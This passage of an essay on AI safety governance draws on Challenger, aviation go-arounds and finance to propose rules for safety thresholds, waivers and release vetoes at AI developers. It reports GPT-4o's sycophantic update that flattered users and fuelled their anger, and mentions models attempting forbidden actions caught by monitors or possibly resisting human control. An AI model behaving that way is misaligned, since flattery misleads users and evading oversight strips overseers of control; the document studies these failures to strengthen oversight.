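Some studies have found little or no escalation. *Escalation Bias* reports little evidence of it among 365 people in seven experimental comparisons involving advertising and product design. In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which one to four wells had turned out dry. The geologists became less willing to continue as the number of dry wells rose. A dry well is clearly bad news, and geologists know how to interpret it. Test results for an AI model are often easier to explain away, so a developer has less reason to expect its experts to correct themselves.

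### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Airlines give a clear stopping rule to the people best placed to apply it, but those people rarely follow it. Flight crews must abandon the landing, or "go around", when an approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on only about 3% of those.

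This matters because approach and landing accounts for about 65% of aviation accidents each year. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the end or side of the runway. Deciding to go around could have prevented 83% of them. The report multiplies the two percentages to conclude that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. The case for the rule doesn't depend on that calculation, which is doubtful because it assumes the figure for runway excursions also holds for every other kind of approach and landing accident.

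The project surveyed pilots and airline managers around the world about their decisions. Pilots were largely unaware of the risks of continuing an unstable approach and thought the criteria for a stable one were unrealistic. Crews also communicated poorly about whether to go around. Managers were generally disengaged from the problem and thought the risk was low. Across the industry, people had come to accept that crews would ignore the rule to go around, an example of normalisation of deviance. Unstable approaches often end in safe landings, which makes the next crew less likely to think the rule is necessary.

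The pilots' doubts about the criteria had some basis. Just over half of the landing excursions followed approaches that were fully stable until landing. Going around also has risks, and crews reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Delaying the release of an AI model can also do harm, for example by keeping a useful security tool from people who defend computer networks.

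The report recommends that the Foundation revise the definition of a stable approach and the height at which crews check it. The Foundation should also separate that definition from the rule on when to go around, so that crews keep deciding whether to go around all the way to the runway. The report says airlines should set targets for how often crews obey the go-around rule, and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing anyone. Auditors and regulators should check these figures too. Blajev and Curtis suggest that automatic cockpit alerts could be the most effective single change, because they reduce the need for a pilot under pressure to judge whether the approach is stable.

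The Foundation had drafted new guidelines by the time the report appeared, but its review committee wanted to test them in normal operations before adopting them. Loosening a rule this way is better than keeping the old one on paper while everyone ignores it. Several airlines had begun to address the problem on their own, but according to the report, the change would be easier if the industry acted together.

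An AI developer can copy the most basic part of this work by keeping count of what happens each time a test result reaches a threshold. It can record whether the required action followed, how long it took and, if it didn't follow, who decided against it. A compliance rate of 3% would then alert the board to a problem that many airline managers apparently did not know they had. The developer can also automate part of the response by immediately locking the model to everyone outside the test team when a result exceeds the threshold, so that somebody has to deliberately unlock it.

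### Drawing a line for the situation

However, automatic rules cannot cover every problem. Jan Hayes, an Australian safety researcher, did fieldwork with operational managers at a nuclear power station, a chemical plant and an air traffic control provider. The managers had to decide whether to keep working when something went wrong that the rules did not settle. They checked the state of their safety barriers, such as alarms, backup equipment and trained staff. They then set a limit for that situation, a "line in the sand", and stopped if the situation reached it.

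Suppose one of two gas detectors at a chemical plant fails in the morning. The rules allow work to continue with one detector, but the manager knows that two experienced operators are also away. She decides to keep the plant running with extra patrols, and to shut it down if the second detector gives any trouble or the repair isn't finished by six o'clock. At six, the repair crew may well say it needs only one more hour. She can refuse more easily because she set the limit in the morning, when nobody was asking her for an extension.

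Hayes's managers used judgment to choose the limit and then treated it as a rule. A written policy can't anticipate every combination of a failed detector, absent staff and bad weather, but an experienced manager can assess the one she faces. The same approach addresses part of the case for flexible policies at AI developers, because a company can leave room for judgment without leaving the decision open until the last day.

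Some of the managers in the 1997 experiment ignored limits they had set themselves, which suggests that whoever sets a limit should write it down and give it to someone else who can enforce it. Suppose the system monitoring an AI model inside a company breaks down. The engineer in charge might allow work to continue for four hours while staff check the model's actions by hand. She would send that limit to the security team, which would switch the model off after four hours unless monitoring had resumed.

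Hayes's work belongs with research on high-reliability organisations, which carry out dangerous work with few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. They reported that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck who saw a danger had a duty to suspend flying without first asking a superior. Officers might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

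Researchers choose organisations that work well for studies like these, which is the opposite weakness to that of disaster studies. They therefore cannot easily tell whether a practice keeps an organisation safe or whether careless organisations follow it too. A sailor's decision to stop also delays the ship by only minutes, while stopping a release can delay a company by months. The carrier is a good model for a brief halt while somebody investigates, but a less convincing one for giving every employee a permanent veto.

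### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

In April 2025, people at OpenAI noticed a problem with a planned update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, but the company had no procedure for giving their concerns weight in the release decision. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release it.

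Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also talked to each new model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

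OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and admitted that the testers had noticed something its other measurements had missed.

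The favourable measurements were less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's A/B tests used the same kind of ratings. A model trained partly to win users' approval was therefore likely to do well in those tests, whether or not its answers were good for users. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's published principles for its behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

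The testers' warning was also much vaguer than it seems in hindsight. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the danger of sycophancy and were working on related problems, but the release process had no test for it, so the testers had no threshold to point to. The company's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress.

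OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's account does not identify who decided to launch or who could now block a release. It promises only that "we" will take testers more seriously, so the people in charge could still overrule them.

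Testers' vague doubts are worth acting on if doing so is cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers have doubts about 20 updates, five of which have a serious fault. Blocking all 20 would sacrifice 15 good updates. Delaying each by a week for closer tests might cost $500,000, or $10 million in all. If those tests find all five faults, the delays pay for themselves as long as each bad launch would have cost more than $2 million. The company should also record how often testers' doubts prove right, to learn whether they are a useful warning.

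### Who holds these powers at three developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leaders who appoint its members, but it cannot veto their decisions. The board can reverse those decisions, and in September 2024 OpenAI said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. These arrangements cover severe harms, such as those from biological weapons and hacking, but not sycophancy, which helps to explain why there was no obvious body to consider the GPT-4o testers' doubts.

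Anthropic makes a named person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for its policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and this officer decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to proceed. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer. Version 3.0 has a stronger check for cases where the company relies on marginal risk, because either the board or the trust can refuse approval.

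In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist, so he knew the models well and had the standing to challenge the chief executive. But he was also responsible for the research he was supposed to restrain. The escalation experiments suggest that even an honest person in his position would find it hard to see a disappointing safety result as a newcomer would.

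Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework called for committees to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an early warning level. These could include DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. All three were internal, and the framework didn't specify which would act in a given case, so an outsider could not have known in advance whose approval a release needed.

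Under these procedures, managers or internal committees at all three companies made the first decision on most releases. Boards can intervene, but usually only after somebody tells them there is a dispute. A board that receives only the final recommendation will not know whether any testers disagreed with it.

### Dividing the powers

The evidence supports dividing the decision among several people, roughly as follows.

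| Power | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold and test plan | People outside the product team, before any results | Managers followed outside rules better than their own |
| Propose the release | The head of the product team | This person knows the model and should have to make the case |
| Review the evidence | Someone who has not yet formed a view of the model | Early optimism distorts how people read bad results |
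| Delay the release for a week | Any tester | A short delay makes it cheap to act on a vague doubt |
| Veto the release | A safety officer with no product duties | The officer does not have to abandon a project of his or her own |
| Overturn the veto | A committee of the board, in writing | Managers should not be able to remove an obstacle to their own plans |

The person with the veto should report to the board committee, which should also set their pay and decide on any dismissal. If the head of product controls their bonus, the veto has little practical force. The reviewer needs less protection, since they only have to give an honest opinion, but they should still see the raw results as well as the team's summary.

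A company can also create too many vetoes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer independently blocks 10% of safe models and misses 30% of dangerous ones. If two reviewers can each block a release, 9% of dangerous models get through and 19% of safe ones are stopped. With four reviewers, the figures are under 1% and 34%. In practice reviewers will share many of the same mistakes, particularly if they all read the same summary, so the later vetoes add less protection than these figures suggest. One or two well-informed people with real power to stop a release are probably better than many reviewers who must each sign off.

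Organisations need a separate procedure for handling dissent. Before the Challenger launch, engineers argued for a delay and managers overruled them. At an AI developer, a tester who objects to a release should be able to write down what worries him, how confident he is and what result would change his mind. The person proposing the release should answer in writing before the decision, and both documents should go to whoever holds the veto. If the objection is as vague as the one about GPT-4o, the proposer might respond with a new test. If the company releases the model despite the objection, it should check after a few months whether the tester or the proposer was right.

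People will be more willing to stop a release if doing so doesn't harm their careers. Simonson and Staw found that easing people's fear of having to justify themselves reduced escalation, but the 1989 study in a working organisation found no benefit from a related remedy, reducing the risk attached to a project's failure. Biyalogorsky and colleagues quote a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak who counted a product team as a success when it rightly abandoned its idea. An AI developer could similarly pay a team its full bonus when it reports that its own model has crossed a threshold.

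## Handling waivers and changes to the threshold

When a result crosses a threshold, an organisation that still wants to go ahead can waive the threshold for that case, or change it so that the result no longer crosses it. Either can be the right decision. NASA did both with the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission later questioned the engineers and managers, so NASA's decisions are among the best documented of their kind.

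### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster consisted of steel segments joined end to end. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept burning gas inside the rocket, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. By that original standard, any burn meant that the design was not working, but as the damage mounted, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

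| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed, which loosened the seal | Kept the design, although a NASA engineer called that option unacceptable |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests had convinced NASA that the backup ring might not work once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
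| February 1984 | Main rings in two joints burned on a single flight | Accepted burns up to a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring | Accepted the risk |
| June 1985 | A main ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had burned too | Imposed a formal bar on launches, then waived it for every flight |

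The first waiver set aside a rule that the shuttle's systems must be able to survive a failure and still end the mission successfully. NASA approved it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials linked the approval to clearing that flight for launch, but the man who signed it denied any connection. Staff handled the waiver outside the formal control board, though board members signed it. Several managers still believed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases, but nobody had to defend this belief because the waiver did not mention it.

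The 1984 limit came from a calculation that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held its seal, which left a margin of about 5%. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. But the ring that engineers examined in June 1985 had lost almost twice the predicted maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, that this result should have made him doubt the whole analysis.

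Mulloy blamed the leak test that technicians ran before each flight. Putty in the joint could hide a bad seal at low pressure, so NASA had raised the test pressure to blow through the putty. This also left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the first nine flights, engineers found damage in only one joint between segments. After the test pressure for those joints went up to 200 pounds per square inch, six of the next 15 flights had such damage. Engineers at both organisations noticed the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because they needed to know that the rings sealed.

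The formal bar of July 1985, called a launch constraint, was supposed to apply until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy, who had imposed it, could also waive it. In practice, he took it to mean he had to check before each flight whether the latest damage fell within past experience. He waived it six times in a row, and the senior managers responsible for the launches did not know it existed.

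In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the chairman asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at NASA marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake. Because of it, Challenger flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

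### The burden of proof on the last night

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly, and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, had said he was "appalled" by this advice but refused to launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing for a delay. A senior executive then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its recommendation.

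Normally, Thiokol had to convince NASA that a rocket was ready. That night, Boisjoly testified, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". They could not meet that standard because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Lund said he did not notice until days later that the roles had switched.

The choice of who must prove what can determine a decision before anyone looks at the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence suggests a 10% chance of disaster. If the people who want to launch must show that the chance is below 1%, the launch stops. If the people who want to wait must show that it is above 90%, the launch goes ahead. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for any estimate between 1% and 90%.

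The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. They and the managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, and found damage in both warm and cool weather, but they left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission later included those flights. It showed that all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

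### Sincere mistake or knowing gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of this launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account, in which the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Each safe return had made a burned ring look more normal. She contrasted this with the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers know they are breaking a safety rule, weigh the pros and cons, and take the risk.

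Much of the record supports Vaughan. Thiokol put the damage on charts and NASA's booster staff discussed it in their reviews, which people gambling in secret would be unlikely to do. Even Boisjoly had accepted part of the reasoning. In July 1985 he warned in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew, yet he testified that certain test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning those within the range of past flights.

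Other parts of the record fit Vaughan's account less well. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature was cut to one page for the top-level review, and that page left temperature out. Someone may have wanted to keep bad news from senior managers, or each level may have passed up only what it thought the next level needed, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre that managed the boosters, reports the commission's view that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. That wording is consistent with either explanation.

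A penalty for overriding a threshold deters people who know they are overriding it, but does little to deter people who think they are applying the rule sensibly to a familiar problem. They need someone to show them the original standard, preferably someone who did not take part in the earlier exceptions. Since an organisation can rarely tell in advance which kind of manager it has, it should have both protections.

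### Why near misses reassure people

A shuttle that returned safely with burned seals had a near miss, an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people respond to such events. In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, although luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

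In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one exercise, they entered each day's operations after seeing estimates of possible wheel damage. Everyone received the same information about failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

They felt less at risk, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this calculated risk from the risk that people feel. A developer therefore cannot detect complacency just by asking its staff for a probability, because they may write 5% in every report and still treat the danger more casually each time. A threshold that requires an action at 5%, however relaxed people feel, gives some protection against this.

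A safe outcome carries some information, but less than people tend to think. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have returned safely 38% of the time. Burn damage to the booster joints on earlier flights was more informative than the safe landings. To use invented figures, suppose a sound joint burns on 10% of flights and a flawed one on 60%. Suppose also that the shuttle returns safely 99.9% of the time with a sound joint and 97% of the time with a flawed one. Someone who starts out thinking a flaw is 50% likely, and then learns only that a flight returned safely, should put the chance of a flaw at just over 49%. If they also learn that the joint burned, the chance rises to 85%.

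Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argued in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that different types of near miss can lead people to relax or to act, using situations that included hurricanes and an oil rig facing a storm. Leaders may also influence the response. A later study of problems on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The study was observational, so something else may have changed along with the leaders' emphasis.

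An AI developer will face the same problem when a monitor stops a model from doing something forbidden and no harm follows. The monitor worked, but the model still made the attempt, and the next one might take a form the monitor does not recognise. The company should log the attempt as both a success for the monitor and a failure of the model's training, and review the two totals separately.

### Changing the measure instead of the limit

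NASA left a long record of waivers. An organisation leaves less of a record if it keeps its limit and changes how it measures. JPMorgan Chase changed its measure in 2012, during the London Whale affair. When its traders breached a risk limit, the bank raised the limit until a new model took effect. The new model gave a lower figure for the risk they were taking, so they were no longer in breach.

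Switching to a model that gives a lower risk estimate is worse than granting a single waiver. Suppose a bank's limit on its estimated loss is 100, the old model puts the loss at 120, and a new model puts it at 70. The switch removes the breach and also lets the traders increase their position by 43% before they reach the limit again. If the old model was right, the estimated loss should then be 171, whereas a waiver for the original breach would have allowed only 120.

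New models are often better than old ones, so it would be foolish to ban changing them. An organisation can run both for a while and convert the limit to the new scale. If the old model gives 120 and the new one 70 for the same positions, a limit of 100 on the old scale corresponds to about 58 on the new one. Anyone who wants a limit above 58 is asking to take more risk, and should have to argue for that separately from the change of model. Similarly, an AI developer that replaces a test can run the old and new versions on several earlier AI models and find the new score that matches the old threshold.

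### Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking

Google DeepMind changed both its wording and its test in 2025. Version 2.0 of its safety framework is dated 4 February and version 3.0 is dated 22 September, according to the company's list of versions. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the two versions of the first threshold for helping people carry out cyber attacks.

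| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly" assists with high-impact attacks | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks |
| Size of the effect | Cuts the attacker's overall cost or resources to a tenth or less | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Hard challenges solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Older set: 11 of 12 | Newer set: 0 of 13 |

Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 older challenges. Watchorn and Frederiksen conclude that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the threshold as Google wrote it in February, and that the September version allowed the company to classify the model as below it. They accept that Google may have acted in good faith, but object that outsiders cannot tell a real improvement in safety from a reclassification while the company controls the definition, the threshold and the test.

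Google said it had expected the older challenges to become too easy to measure its models' growing abilities, so it had developed harder and more realistic ones. The scores support this, since a test on which a model gets 11 out of 12 can barely measure further improvement. Google's critics could make the comparison only because Google also reported the result on the older set.

There is also a case for the new wording. A tenfold saving matters little if the attack took little time or money to begin with, and a much smaller saving could be disastrous if it let many more criminals carry out a major attack. A definition based on expected harm is also closer to what Koessler and her co-authors recommend. But expected harm is harder to check than the time and money a model saves an attacker, which an outsider could at least try to measure. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called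 its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain", for lack of historical data.

Version 3.0 also made the framework stricter in some ways. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to models that might resist human control. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version went further, adding warning levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a full threshold and raising the security standard for misuse risks. These changes make it unlikely that the company only wanted to weaken its rules, but it could still have weakened one threshold that stood in the way of a particular model.

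The scores do not show whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the February threshold. That threshold concerned attackers' costs, and a model could solve 11 challenges without having a tenfold effect on those costs. The score of zero on the new set also does not show that the model was far below the September threshold, because a model that could solve one in five such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. The drop from nearly all to none also suggests a wide gap in difficulty between the two sets, so models of quite different ability could get the same pair of scores.

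The timing is equally ambiguous. Google revised the framework about two months before the release, which is only limited evidence of erosion. Internal drafts could show whether anyone had proposed the new wording before seeing Gemini 3 Pro's results. Google could have removed much of the doubt without publishing drafts by saying whether the model met the February definition and why. If it did, Google could have argued that the old definition was wrong.

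### Four mechanisms in AI companies

One revision is limited evidence, and Barkett and colleagues ask whether the whole industry is drifting. They look for four mechanisms drawn from the Challenger disaster, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where operators had grown used to handling faults with informal workarounds.

| Mechanism | How it worked in a past disaster | Where Barkett and colleagues see it in AI |
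|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to wait | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and quiet releases count as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, safety information never reached people able to act on it | Warnings from safety teams may not reach or affect release decisions |
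| Weakening outside oversight | Boeing staff did much of the regulator's safety work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

The fourth claim is the easiest to verify, because the frameworks show that company leaders hold most of the power. "Weakening" may be the wrong word, though, because outside oversight of AI was never strong and, according to the same analysis, is embryonic. The evidence for structural secrecy is thinner. It consists largely of public statements by researchers who resigned, some of whom described products taking priority over safety. They know a great deal about what happened inside, but researchers who stayed and were satisfied have less reason to speak.

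Barkett and colleagues also argue that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA. For this they mainly cite general work on AI races rather than records of particular decisions, and at least one decision went the other way. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold, without first requiring proof that it had. A useful check on any developer is what it does when its evidence is inconclusive, because the burden of proof decides the outcome in those cases.

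Barkett and colleagues compared three disasters that they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations drift. A researcher who studied ten that had disasters would find drift in all ten, whether the total number of disasters was ten or 900. A review they cite of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail found the same mechanisms in every industry, which makes it more likely that drift is common. If drift is common and disasters are rare, most drift does not end in disaster.

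Other differences could make the risk for AI developers higher or lower than it was for NASA. Engineers could measure the burn on an O-ring, while an AI model's faults are harder to see and harder to tell from normal behaviour. But AI developers employ large safety teams and publish research on the very failures they fear, which NASA's booster managers did not. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk is not enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to show.

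They do suggest a test for telling drift from learning. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitive events such as a rival's launch if its standards are drifting. Suppose a company has loosened its rules 12 times, nine of them within a month of a rival's launch. If 40% of days fall within a month of a launch, chance alone would produce nine or more about 1.5% of the time, so this would be good evidence of drift. But if rivals launch so often that the figure is 90%, nine is slightly fewer than chance would produce, and the test is uninformative. These figures are invented, but leading developers now release models often enough to make the second case a worry. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only launches that took the lead from the company, and by listing those launches before they look at the revisions.

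### A procedure for waivers and changes

An organisation cannot wait for researchers to establish whether it is drifting, but it can set up a procedure that allows justified exceptions and makes unjustified ones easier to notice. The first rule is that when a result reaches the threshold, the organisation takes the required action before it considers a waiver or a change. The burden of proof then falls, as it should, on those who want to use the model, who have to show that it is safe before it is unlocked. If the model stays in use during the argument, those who want to stop its use have to show that it is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before the Challenger launch.

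The record below applies the procedure to the earlier hacking clause, which requires a developer to act if a model completes two of 20 simulated attacks.

| Entry | Waiver (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Result | The model completed three of 20 attacks on 3 March |
| Action taken first | The company locked the model to everyone outside the test team the same day |
| Exception | Twelve security staff may use the model to find flaws in the company's own software |
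| Reason | A scan by the previous model missed two serious flaws; the staff will work on a network with no internet connection |
| What would prove this wrong | Any attempt by the model to reach a system outside that network |
| Signature | A safety officer with no product duties |
| Expiry | 2 April, or at once if the model makes such an attempt |
| Count | Third waiver this year, in five cases where a model reached a threshold |

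The written reason should state the belief the exception depends on. NASA's managers approved the 1983 waiver partly because they thought the backup ring would nearly always work. If the waiver had stated that assumption, later readers could have checked it against subsequent tests. The reason should also cite evidence specific to the new case. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier safe releases as precedent rather than proof, and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each more capable model. They also suggest a pre-mortem before each release, in which the team imagines that the release has ended in disaster and works out which decisions caused it. The answers would help the team fill in the entry on what would prove the waiver wrong.

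The person who approves a waiver should not be the one who needs it. Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy was responsible for getting the boosters ready, and he both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. No one independent was on the call the night before the launch either. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

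An expiry date stops an exception from becoming permanent by neglect, but it doesn't prevent repeated renewals. Mulloy's waivers in effect covered one flight each, and he kept renewing them on much the same grounds. A renewal should be harder to get than the original waiver. The first might need the safety officer's approval, the second that of a board committee, and after that the organisation would have to either fix the problem or openly propose a different threshold. The tracking system should keep the problem open until someone has tested the fix. A plan to fix it later, which was all Thiokol had in December 1985, should not be enough to close it.

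The organisation should publish how many waivers it has granted and how many times a result reached a threshold. Three waivers might be too many or very few, depending on whether there were three such results or 300. From July 1985 into January 1986, NASA's booster managers waived the launch constraint before every flight. Senior managers would have found it hard to overlook a waiver rate of 100% on one line of a report. A company can delay publishing details that would help an attacker, but the count itself reveals little.

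Publishing a count of waivers creates an incentive to avoid recording them. Staff might describe a waiver as an "interpretation" of the rule, or choose a test that the model is likely to pass. The definition of a waiver should therefore cover any decision to proceed without the required action after a result reaches the threshold, whatever the company calls it. It should also cover discarding a result or switching tests after seeing the score.

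Changes that loosen the threshold also need a delay before they apply. Kydland and Prescott suggested a fixed two-year delay, but AI models change too quickly for one period to suit every case, so the developer can tie the delay to the model instead. A looser threshold, or a new test that makes the threshold harder to reach, would apply only to models whose main training starts after the company adopts the change. The company could not then loosen a rule to clear a model it has already trained, so its reasons for the change are more likely to concern the rule itself. Stricter rules can take effect at once.

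Under this rule, Google would have judged Gemini 3 Pro by both the February and September definitions. That might have required extra safeguards the model did not need, but a company in this position could ask for a waiver on the ground that the old definition was faulty. The public would then see an exception for a named model, with a reason and an expiry date. A developer could still try to escape the delay by lightly retraining a finished model and calling it new, so the rule should depend on when the main training run started rather than on the model's name.

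## Holding a threshold when rivals do not

Besides leaving room for waivers, several AI developers' safety frameworks say the developer may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted 13 organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks compared risk with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

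### The clauses and their conditions

| Framework | Comparison with rivals | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires | Rigorously confirm the rival's release; judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival and share information to show it |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures and poses a serious risk; Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
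| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its recommended security levels | For example, its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | None, because the comparison is part of the threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It counts the help a model gives beyond available tools, including models that anyone can download | None, because the comparison is part of the assessment |
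| Amazon, February 2025 | It counts the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models | None, because the comparison is part of the threshold |

OpenAI's clause was still in force when the company assessed Astra in September 2026. Anthropic has since replaced its clause with the commitments on competitors in version 3.0 of its policy. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, so its clause may differ in the newer text.

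OpenAI set itself the most demanding conditions of the six. It has to announce when it lowers a safeguard, so outsiders would at least know. A Meta model that adds nothing to what a rival's model already makes possible never reaches the threshold, so Meta has no rule to waive and nothing to announce.

Read literally, Meta's definition could mean that neither of two equally dangerous models counts as critical, even if nobody could have carried out an attack without one of them. If Meta and a rival released such models in the same week, Meta could argue that the attack would have happened without its model, and a rival with the same wording could argue the same about its own. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

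Comparisons with rivals became more common as the frameworks aged, much as the averaging model of aspiration levels would predict. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks had no such comparison, but both companies added one in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, then removed that line in September.

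### Whether a rival's risk excuses more of your own

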